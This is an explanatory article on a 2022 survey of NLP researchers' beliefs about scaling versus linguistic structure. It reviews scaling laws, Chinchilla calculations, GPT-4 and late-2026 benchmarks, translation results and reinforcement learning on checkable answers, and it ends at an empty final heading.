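# What language researchers believed in 2022 about scaling and linguistic structure, and how those beliefs have fared

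## What the 2022 survey asked and how researchers answered

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds and studies computer systems that handle human language, including systems for translation, summarisation, question answering and chat. For much of the field's history, researchers gave their systems explicit knowledge about language, such as dictionaries that separate the senses of a word or grammars that break a sentence into its parts. By 2022, developers of the leading systems instead trained a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, to predict text from a very large collection. This first stage is called pretraining. Later stages, known together as post-training, shape how the model behaves or reasons, for example through human feedback. Successive pretrained models used more text and computing power, and they generally got better. This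 raised the question of whether further increases would be enough.

Part of the disagreement concerned inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning system prefer some generalisations over others before it has seen the data. For example, infinitely many rules fit the numbers 2, 4 and 6, so a program that predicts 8 next does so because something in its design favours simple, regular steps. Every learning system has some inductive bias, but researchers disagree about how much of it experts should build in on purpose. A designer who thinks of sentences as phrases nested inside phrases can force a network to combine words that way, or can use a general-purpose network and hope that it learns nesting from enough text.

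In May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT came out, eleven researchers, most of them at New York University, asked their colleagues about this and other disputed questions. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The team modelled the survey, which they called the NLP Community Metasurvey, on the PhilPapers Surveys of professional philosophers. It was a "metasurvey" because respondents gave their own opinions and also guessed how many of their colleagues shared them. The team suspected that researchers often misjudge what their field thinks and then spend effort defending positions that hardly anyone disputes.

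### How the survey worked

Respondents marked each of 32 statements "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". The team left out a neutral option because they wanted people to take a side, and they told anyone with even a slight leaning to pick a "weakly" answer. People who could not take a side could call the question ill-posed, say that they knew too little, or decline to answer. Fewer than 20% did so on any statement, and the percentages exclude them.

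At the end of each group of statements, respondents guessed what share of the field would agree, choosing one of five bands, each 20 points wide. The authors averaged the midpoints of the chosen bands to get the predicted agreement. (One quirk of this method is that somebody who rightly guessed "0–20%" counts as having guessed 10%.)

In the survey, "the field" meant everyone who had published at least two papers in the previous three years at the venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional society for NLP. Its organizers counted 6,323 such people. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 met this definition, or about 5% of those eligible, and all the published results concern these 327.

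### The statements and the answers

Four statements dealt with scale and structure. The first, Q2-1 in the questionnaire, is the scaling statement. Respondents who agreed with it believed that "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application" in the field, given the compute (computing power) and data "that could come to exist this century". The authors meant it as a strong version of the Bitter Lesson, the computer scientist Rich Sutton's 2019 thesis that general methods which exploit computation are the most effective in the end. Scale maximalism means agreement with the scaling statement.

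Researchers who agreed with Q2-2, the statement on linguistic structure, held that "discrete general-purpose representations of language structure grounded in linguistic theory" "will be necessary" for practical solutions to some of the field's important real-world problems. Its examples were word sense, syntax and semantic graphs. A discrete representation uses separate labelled pieces, such as a tree that marks one noun as the subject of a verb, whereas a neural network uses long lists of numbers.

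Q2-3, the inductive-bias statement, made the same claim of necessity about "expert-designed strong inductive biases", such as "universal grammar, symbolic systems, or cognitively-inspired computational primitives". Universal grammar is the hypothesis that people are born with constraints on what a human language can be like. Symbolic systems manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

Researchers who agreed with Q2-4 thought it "likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030" would draw clearly on specific, non-trivial findings from the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. Those who agreed with Q5-1, later in the survey, thought the field "focuses too much on scaling up machine learning models".

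| Statement | Agreed | Predicted agreement | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2-1: scaling existing techniques will be enough | 17% | 47% | −30 |
| Q2-2: linguistic structure will be necessary | 50% | 38% | +12 |
| Q2-3: expert-designed inductive biases will be necessary | 51% | 37% | +14 |
| Q2-4: linguistics or cognitive science will inspire a top-five system | 61% | 42% | +19 |
| Q5-1: the field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% | +14 |

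The 30-point gap on the scaling statement was the largest in the whole survey. Researchers thought that nearly half their field were scale maximalists, when fewer than one in five respondents were. On every other line of the table they erred the opposite way and took their colleagues to be keener on scale, or cooler towards linguistics, than the answers turned out to be. (At one point the text of the ACL paper gives the prediction for Q2-3 as 31%. Its figures show 37%, and only 37% fits the authors' remark that respondents underestimated the three pro-structure views by 12 to 19 points.)

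Responses to a separate question support the same conclusion. A third of respondents expected the most influential advances of the next ten years to come from new ways of formulating problems and designing tasks. This was the most popular answer, though only 12% had predicted it would be.

Women were more likely than men to think linguistic structure would be necessary (65% versus 42%). They also agreed more often with Q2-3 and Q2-4, though those differences were not statistically significant. The predictions were closer to the men's answers.

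Respondents' opinions on these questions were related to some degree. Michael and colleagues computed Spearman correlations, which run from −1 to +1 and measure how closely people's ranking on one question follows their ranking on another. Respondents who thought linguistic structure necessary tended to see too much focus on scale (+0.34) and to doubt that a model trained only on text could understand language (−0.38). Scale maximalists tended to believe that such a model could (+0.30). Michael and colleagues describe "LM optimist" and "LM pessimist" positions (LM is short for language model), but they warn that the correlations are weak to moderate and that individuals do not divide cleanly into camps. They also searched for the combination of answers that best accounted for the differences between people, and it explained only 11.7% of the variation. They named this combination "Scaling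 Maximalism", although the scaling statement is not among its five most heavily weighted items, perhaps because so few people agreed with it.

### What the answers commit people to

If the scaling statement is true, the techniques of 2022 can solve every important problem in NLP given enough compute and data, and nothing beyond those techniques is necessary. Q2-2 and Q2-3 are then both false, unless the techniques of 2022 already contained the structure in question. That is hard to argue for syntax trees. It is a little easier to argue for inductive bias, since someone could say that experts designed the networks too, but the examples in the inductive bias statement suggest something much stronger than the general-purpose networks then in use.

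Rejecting the scaling statement does not imply accepting either of the other two. Someone who rejects it believes only that scaling up 2022 techniques will not solve at least one important problem. A new learning method with no linguistics in it might solve that problem, or the problem might never be solved. A researcher could therefore reject all three statements without contradiction, and anyone who expected new general methods to solve the remaining problems should have rejected all three.

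At least about a third of respondents rejected both Q2-1 and Q2-2, since at most 67% (17% plus 50%) could have accepted either one. This figure is approximate because slightly different people abstained on each statement. The share who rejected Q2-3 as well could be anywhere from zero to 49%. Zero is possible because the three agreement rates add up to 118%, so everyone could have accepted at least one statement. The true share depends on how many people accepted both Q2-2 and Q2-3, which the paper does not report.

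Two reasonable assumptions narrow the range. If scale maximalists were consistent, they rejected both of the structure statements, and subtracting their 17 points from the 49% leaves at most 32% who rejected all three. If answers to Q2-2 and Q2-3 were also independent of each other, about 24.5% rejected both (0.50 × 0.49), and subtracting 17 gives a rough lower figure of 7 or 8%. Views on the two went together, according to the survey report, which raises that figure. So the belief that NLP needed something new, but nothing from linguists or other experts in particular, probably had a real following in 2022, but it was a minority view even though 83% rejected the scaling statement.

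Nobody can fully settle any of the three statements yet. The scaling statement covers all the resources that could exist this century, so a problem that remains unsolved in 2026 does not refute it. A solution that uses a new method does not refute it either, because existing techniques might have solved the same problem with more compute. Nor does such a solution confirm it, because the statement is about what scaling existing techniques can solve.

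Q2-2 and Q2-3 are claims of necessity. A practical solution without linguistic structure shows that the structure was unnecessary for that problem, but a solution that uses it doesn't show that it was necessary, since another route may exist. Evidence can therefore weaken the two claims one problem at a time, but it disproves them only when every important problem has a solution without the structure or biases they describe. People can also disagree about which problems are "important" and what it means to "practically solve" them. Q2-4 at least sets a date, though people may still disagree in 2030 about what counts as clear inspiration.

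### How much weight the numbers can bear

Of the respondents, 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of ACL members, and only 8% came from Asia and the Pacific, compared with 26%. Academics made up 73% and people in industry 22%. More than three quarters followed or posted about NLP on Twitter, where 37% had heard of the survey. The survey team did not reweight the answers, partly because the few respondents from Asia would then have represented many colleagues who did not respond. Even in a random sample of this size, a figure near 50% would have a margin of error of five or six points either way, so the answers to Q2-2 and Q2-3 can be read only as an even split.

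The survey's statements are strongly worded, partly by design. In an online post, *Survey of NLP Researchers*, one of the organisers explained that pilot participants had steered the team towards framings that people saw as controversial. A respondent who only leaned towards thinking linguistic structure necessary counts in the 50% as much as a firm believer. The team advertised the survey as taking about 20 minutes, which leaves less than 20 seconds for each of the 32 statements and 32 guesses, and Michael and colleagues suspect that some people swapped a hard question for an easier one. They suggest reading the answers as "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior". For example, a respondent might reject the scaling statement because it sounds like the slogan of a camp they dislike, without having thought through what compute could do by 2099. The answers also date from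 mid-2022, and after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, Michael and colleagues raised the possibility that opinions had moved.

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) put more trust in the comparison between answers and guesses, because vague or loaded wording should affect both alike. That reasoning holds for wording but not for the make-up of the sample, since respondents were guessing about all 6,323 eligible authors, while the answers came from a largely academic 5%. The researchers concede that some respondents may have pictured more colleagues from industry, where enthusiasm for scale is more common. Only a very large difference between those who answered and those who did not could explain a gap of 30 points, but a smaller difference could explain a gap of 12. Confidence was not a reliable sign of accuracy. In the first version of the paper, the few respondents who were completely confident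 in their guesses missed by 20.9 points on average, more than any other group.

### The "surprisingly popular" rule

The survey paper mentions a known way to use guesses about other people's answers. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed choosing the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, whether or not it gets the most votes. Its example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes; the capital is Harrisburg.

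Suppose 60% of people say yes in the real world, and 90% would say yes in a world where Philadelphia really was the capital. People have a sense of both figures but don't know which world they are in, so they predict a yes vote somewhere between the two. The actual yes vote, 60%, is lower than predicted and the no vote is higher, so the rule correctly picks "no". The minority who know about Harrisburg also know that most people don't, and the rule uses that knowledge through their predictions. Across 490 questions, on subjects from state capitals to skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote.

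Applied to the 2022 survey, the rule picks "disagree" on the scaling statement and "agree" on the other four in the table. A large majority had already disagreed with the scaling statement, so the rule changes nothing there. It matters most for linguistic structure, where the vote was tied. Respondents had expected only 38% to agree, so the rule breaks the tie in favour of necessity. Guesswork is unlikely to explain that low prediction, because people with no idea what their colleagues think tend to guess around 50%. Such guesses could account for some of the 47% predicted for the scaling statement, but not for predictions of 37% and 38%.

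Michael and colleagues rightly decline to treat these picks as true. Prelec and colleagues note that the rule finds the answer that best fits the evidence people have, which can be wrong if that evidence is incomplete or misleading. Its record on forecasts is modest. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tried it on American football games. It did worse than a majority vote among all their participants (51.4% correct against 53.9%) and slightly better than one among those who had scored well on a football quiz (60.2% against 59%). NLP researchers presumably know their field well enough to resemble the second group. But nobody in 2022 knew what another decade of scaling would do, whereas some of the people asked about Pennsylvania already knew its capital.

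## The view that scaling existing techniques would be enough

Scale maximalists were guessing about the future too, but they had a good deal of evidence to extrapolate from.

### The Bitter Lesson

Supporters of this view took their historical argument from Sutton's (2019) essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that AI researchers had for 70 years repeated the mistake of building human knowledge into their systems instead of relying on computation. Chess programmers tried to capture how people understand the game, but in 1997 a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Go researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search, but about 20 years later programs that combined search with learning from self-play overtook theirs. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against systems that contained knowledge of words, speech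 sounds and the human vocal tract.

Sutton's explanation is that the price of computation keeps falling exponentially, while researchers plan as if the amount available to them were fixed. With a fixed amount, building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve results, and it does help at first. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and the built-in knowledge tends to make a system harder to scale. Methods that can use the extra computation, chiefly search and learning, then perform better. On this view, syntax trees are built-in knowledge of the same kind as hand-written rules about pawns in a chess program.

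This supports a weaker conclusion than the scaling statement, because Sutton did not claim that anyone had already found the right general methods. Go needed self-play learning, whereas learning played little part in the 1997 chess machine. Someone could accept the whole essay and still disagree with Q2-1 because they expected the decisive method to be one that nobody had invented yet. The examples are also hand-picked, and most come from fields where success is easy to judge. Scale maximalists needed evidence about the technique in use by 2022, which was to train a transformer (a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017) to predict text.

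### Bigger models, same recipe

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) provided some evidence for this view. It introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. The training method was mostly a scaled-up version of the one used for GPT-2. The researchers tested GPT-3 without training it for any particular task. They gave it a text containing an instruction and typically 10 to 100 worked examples, and the model continued the text. On the TriviaQA quiz questions, it got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The last figure was a record for systems that answer without looking anything up, even though the competing systems had been trained on the task.

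Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions. On most tasks, scores rose smoothly with size, and the larger models got more out of the examples. GPT-3 still struggled to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it did poorly on some reading comprehension tests, including RACE. In April 2022, a month before the survey opened, Google presented PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters. It could explain jokes, and it solved multi-step word problems much better when prompted to write out its reasoning. Michael and colleagues cite PaLM as one of the developments that had people talking about scale.

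### Scaling laws and a worked example

Scores on individual tests are erratic, so researchers who study scale usually look at a model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 10% would have a loss of 2.30.

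Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss fell along smooth curves as they increased model size, data and compute. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, provided that data and compute did not run short. The network's shape mattered little. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This result was encouraging for scale maximalists, but it mainly concerned the proportions of a single architecture and could not rule out a better one. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory of why the laws held.

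Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the model's loss.
- N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training data.
- E is the floor, the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.
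- A/N^α is the penalty for a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited data.
- A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from their results, together with E. They got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The table applies the formula to two real models and one hypothetical one. Gopher was an earlier DeepMind model, and Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla to test their findings. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the two real models needed about the same compute. A model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters, trained on ten times its data, would need 100 times as much compute.

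| | Gopher | Chinchilla | Ten times Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 0.3 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Floor (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Size penalty (A/N^α) | 0.052 | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Data penalty (B/D^β) | 0.251 | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Loss (L) | 1.99 | 1.94 | 1.81 |

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters. Raising that number to the power of 0.34 gives about 4,870, and dividing 406.4 by 4,870 gives a size penalty of 0.083. The data penalty is 410.7 divided by about 2,520, or 0.163. Adding both penalties to the floor of 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 1.94.

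Under the formula, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.81. Since no model can get below 1.69, this halves the part of the loss that can be reduced, from 0.247 to 0.124. The geometric mean of the probability that the model assigns to the right token rises from 14% to 16%, and the ceiling is 18%. Each further halving would take about another hundredfold increase in compute.

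Gopher was a poor use of compute because it was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Its design followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who had recommended that developers with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, and their model, Chinchilla, beat Gopher on nearly every test at a quarter of the size. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. On the harder part of RACE, where GPT-3 had struggled, Chinchilla scored 82.3% and Gopher 71.6%.

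Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph in the DeepMind paper and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The fitting software had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse. The new estimates are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these, the same hundredfold increase reduces the loss from 1.97 to 1.89, and the part above the floor from 0.157 to 0.069.

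The general picture still holds, and the avoidable loss now falls by slightly more than half. But the floor rose by 0.13, as much as the whole gain in the worked example. Nobody can measure the floor directly, and any estimate of how much further the loss can fall depends on it. The advice on balancing size and data is more secure. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it held under various changes in the analysis.

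### Why lower loss does not show which tasks are solved

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little bearing on whether a model gets a task right. A missing "not" can reverse the meaning of a contract but hardly affect the average. A model can lower its loss by getting better at names and stock phrases while making no progress at arithmetic. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in all 19 parts of a large and varied collection, yet it did worse in four MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics, the latter by 32% to Gopher's 37%. Some of that may be chance, but lower average loss did not bring higher scores in every subject.

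Even a model that reached the loss floor might not give true answers, since a perfect predictor of human text would also predict human mistakes. But Chinchilla's results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, gave scale maximalists some encouragement. The model scored 43.6% without examples in the prompt, compared with 29.5% for Gopher.

Kaplan and colleagues had raised the general problem by comparing falling loss to economic growth, which can be smooth overall and still be no guide to the particular technologies behind it. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, later pooled existing results and found that task scores followed a simple trend with loss in only 39% of cases. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes more encouraging evidence that models with the same loss have the same level of ability, even if they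 differ in size and architecture, as long as they are trained on the same data. Both findings can be true, because loss may track ability closely among existing models even if the trend cannot safely be extended to the next one.

### GPT-4 and the shock to the field

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a stricter test of these methods. Shortly after training began, the company accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from runs that used up to 10,000 times less compute. It also forecast, with good results, how often the model would solve certain programming problems, though it left out the 15 hardest. Other abilities remained hard to predict. For example, earlier models had got worse as they grew at judging whether a bet was wise regardless of its outcome, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

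OpenAI also gave GPT-4 a range of exams meant for people:

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (US lawyers) | about 10th percentile | about 90th percentile |
| GRE Verbal (graduate admissions) | about 63rd percentile | about 99th percentile |
| GRE Writing | about 54th percentile | about 54th percentile |
| AP English Literature (high school) | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | below 5th percentile | below 5th percentile |

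OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for the exams. On the multiple-choice questions, the model did as well before post-training as after it, which suggests that the knowledge came from pretraining. This is close to what a scale maximalist would have predicted, although scores on the two writing and literature exams in the table did not improve. The bar result was also less impressive than it looked. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) describes a reanalysis that put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people who sat the July exam and the 45th percentile of qualified attorneys, falling to the 15th percentile of attorneys on the written parts. OpenAI disclosed neither the model's size nor its training compute, so outsiders could not tell how much of the improvement was due to scale.

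By then ChatGPT had already upended NLP. Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former researchers for an oral history published in 2025. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania had felt the shock earlier, when he tried GPT-3 on his students' dissertation topics and thought he could now reproduce a student's five years of work in a month. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI remembered that, within a day of ChatGPT's release, many of the problems researchers were working on "just disappeared". Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, said that a rival often makes a single project pointless, but ChatGPT had done this to entire types of research.

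Julian Michael, the survey's lead author, recalled in an interview thinking that NLP was already "a field in crisis" and that the survey only made the feeling stronger. Sam Bowman, another organiser, had noticed while running a benchmark leaderboard that more and more of the winning entries were old or simple ideas scaled up. Bowman recalled that the people in industry who did the early work on scale had little contact with academic NLP researchers, who saw them as outsiders. This may help explain why respondents overestimated support for the scaling statement so badly, since they would have heard a lot about scale maximalists without knowing how few of their own colleagues agreed. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student, read the survey while attending a conference for the first time and thought, "They sound like nutcases." Before ChatGPT came out, Dugan dismissed the people who expected scaling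 to lead to general intelligence.

Hindsight has probably sharpened these memories. Academics can also abandon a topic before anyone has solved the underlying problem, because they cannot compete with a company's product. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen told Quanta Magazine that language was not "done". Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, described experiments from late 2023 in which the newest GPT models suddenly became very bad at multiplication once the numbers had three or four digits.

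### Which language problems look solved in late 2026

Much of what NLP researchers worked on before 2022 now looks practically solved, at least in widely used languages. Software can tell whether a review is positive, answer questions about a passage and write fluent text on request. Researchers have since made harder exams, such as Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of expert-level questions from many disciplines and includes only questions that leading models had failed. In the paper that introduced it in January 2025, Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8%. Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2", from November 2026, reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with access to tools. The tools mean the two scores are not strictly comparable, but they are unlikely to account for a rise of 66 points on their own.

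Models are less dependable when they do not know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with its AA-Omniscience test. In November 2026, it reported in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed instead of declining on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. A month earlier, in "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...", the firm had reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. These rates differ so widely that developers can probably control how often a model guesses. However, a model could also get a low rate by declining too often, so 4% alone does not make Argon a reliable source.

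Professional work with text is a harder test than an exam. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?", a trial of six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded against that standard, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. In research tasks the models tended to stick with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. These results come from one demanding employer, but identifying what matters is central to summarisation, one of the oldest applications in NLP. Models can summarise an ordinary news article well, but evidently cannot yet summarise a body of research to a professional standard.

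Translation has the longest public record, because the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a competition every year. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2024) said in its subtitle that machine translation was "not solved yet". A year later, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) called for an end to easy test sets. In September 2026, *North Small Translate*, from the AI company Cohere, described WMT24++, an expanded version of the 2024 test, as mostly "solved" by the best systems, and the new 2026 test as significantly harder.

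The best translations have also become difficult to evaluate. Cohere used a large language model as its judge, because older automatic measures no longer agree well with human ratings. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) did the same for 21 language pairs from the 2026 competition. Large general-purpose systems consistently ranked near the top and small open models near the bottom, as a scale maximalist would expect. But the FACET team had no human ratings to check this against. They also suspected that their judge might rate text that stays close to the original, as edited machine translation does, above a human translator's freer choices.

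General models can do well even in languages with little written text. *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (2026) describes a WMT entry for eleven such languages. The entry used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash without further training. For each new text, a search found similar sentences in a collection of existing translations, and these were added to the prompt as examples. This is essentially the method of the GPT-3 paper with a search step added. The entry had the best score in 9 of 19 tasks on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. It won by small margins, though, and the best entry in a competition may still be of little use to a speaker of the language.

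Specialist vocabulary also remains a weakness. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) reports that models translating scientific texts between English and Turkish were still well behind human experts at following expert terminology. In one part of the competition, a model with 4 billion parameters and special training beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2, so size was not the only factor.

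### What the rest of the century could add

These failures leave the scaling statement open because it covers the period to 2100, and the Chinchilla formula gives some idea of what the remaining decades could bring. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute behind the largest model doubled every two years from Chinchilla's level in 2022 until 2100. After 39 doublings, it would be about 550 billion times as large. If developers split the increase evenly between model size and data, the loss would come within 0.005 of the floor under the formula's original constants. But the model would need about 10^18 training tokens, far more text than the web holds. If the data instead stopped growing at 14 trillion tokens, the data penalty would stay at 0.086 however large the model became, so the extra compute would help much less.

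Small languages may never have as much text as scaling requires. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that the 2026 WMT competition had added translation into Ladin and Northern Sámi. Each has only some tens of thousands of speakers, who will not write trillions of words however cheap computation becomes. A scale maximalist can reply that models carry over what they learn from larger languages. GPT-4, for example, did better on MMLU questions in Latvian, Welsh and Swahili than GPT-3.5 did in English. This is a good reply about knowledge of the world, but picking the right answer in Welsh takes much less command of the language than writing it well. If the scaling statement is false, it is more likely to fail on the smallest languages than on any exam.

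## The view that scaling would need new general methods

A researcher could also doubt the scaling statement for reasons unrelated to the size of a language. They might think the remaining problems called for better general learning methods, which would be as useful for code or chess as for text and would not need linguists to design them. The history in the Bitter Lesson supports this view too, since Go programs and language models both needed a new method before extra computing power could help them much. The steeply diminishing returns in the scaling law also support it.

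When Michael and colleagues asked survey respondents which area would produce the most influential advances of the next ten years, though, only 19% chose algorithmic improvements in machine learning, compared with 27% who chose hardware and data scaling.

### What already existed in mid-2022

Whether later events support this view depends on which methods were "established existing techniques" when the survey ran. The table lists the main ones in chronological order. Reinforcement learning, which appears several times, trains a system by scoring what it tries and making it more likely to repeat what scored well.

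| Date | Technique | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Transformer (Google) | A network design that trains efficiently on large amounts of text |
| June 2018 | GPT (OpenAI) | Pretraining a transformer on text, then adapting it to a task |
| January 2022 | Chain-of-thought prompting (Google) | Worked examples in the prompt that lead the model to write out its reasoning |
| March 2022 | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | Reinforcement learning on human feedback, used to make a model follow instructions |
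| March 2022 | STaR (Stanford and Google) | Training a model on its own reasoning, keeping only the attempts that reached the right answer |
| May–June 2022 | *The survey* | |
| December 2022 | Constitutional AI (Anthropic) | Feedback from a model that applies written principles, in place of some human feedback |
| September 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | Large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and long reasoning at the time of use |
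| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | A similar approach, with a published recipe and a downloadable model |

ChatGPT, which shocked the field in November 2022, used essentially the same training method as InstructGPT and no major technique that did not already exist in May. But InstructGPT was only a few months old in May, and its results had already shown that a change of method can matter more than size. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

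Michael and colleagues returned to the question in 2023, when GPT-4 was new. They noted that more training data had brought further gains, but added that "state-of-the-art models also leverage new techniques such as Constitutional AI". In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles. A model also judges which of two answers follows the principles better, and these judgements provide the reward. The rest of the method resembles InstructGPT. If a new source of feedback makes a technique new, then training on checkable answers must also count as new.

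### How training on checkable answers works

1. The developers take a pretrained model and collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known results or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model makes several attempts at the same problem and writes out its reasoning each time. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
3. A program gives each attempt 1 point if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It doesn't grade the reasoning.
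4. The training algorithm compares each mark with the average for that problem. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.
5. The adjusted model attempts the next problems, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times.

In DeepSeek's version of the fourth step, the algorithm subtracts the average mark from each attempt's mark and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how far the marks spread. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its weight is +3.87, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one. If all 16 attempts are right, or all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

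The model can learn to reason without being shown how, because habits such as checking a step or starting again become more common when attempts that contain them succeed more often. DeepSeek reported that the score of its experimental model R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% while its answers grew much longer. Such a model also reasons at length before it answers users' questions, so developers can improve results by using more compute on each question as well as on training.

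### A new technique, or an old one scaled up

A scale maximalist can argue that most of this is old. The basic mathematics of rewarding successful attempts dates from the early 1990s, InstructGPT had applied reinforcement learning to a language model, and STaR had used checkable answers to select reasoning. The method also doesn't work on its own, because a model that never reaches a right answer has nothing to learn from. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes the variety of methods in modern AI as "mostly *harnessing*" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a lot of data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

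The case for calling it new starts from what the training rewards. Pretraining pushes a model towards whatever text a person would probably have written next. Training on checkable answers pushes it towards whatever works, including reasoning that nobody has ever written down. More of the first kind of training is a poor substitute for the second, as figures from Anthropic's chief science officer show. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared models' pretraining loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces these figures for four OpenAI models:

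| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text about equally well, but o1 and o3, which had large amounts of reinforcement learning, score 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, which had a much larger pretraining run, scores only 10 points higher. Between 2024 and 2025, adding reinforcement learning was a more effective way to improve models than adding pretraining, although o3 still depends on everything its base model learned in pretraining.

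The survey's wording slightly favours the "new" reading. Training on checkable answers existed in May 2022, but it was hardly "established", since it came from a two-month-old paper that had tested it on a fairly small model. The Bitter Lesson holds up on either reading, because reinforcement learning is the kind of general method Sutton had in mind. The scaling statement holds up only if "existing" covers any method with a precedent in the literature, a definition so broad that almost nothing in machine learning would count as new.

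### The dispute over diminishing returns

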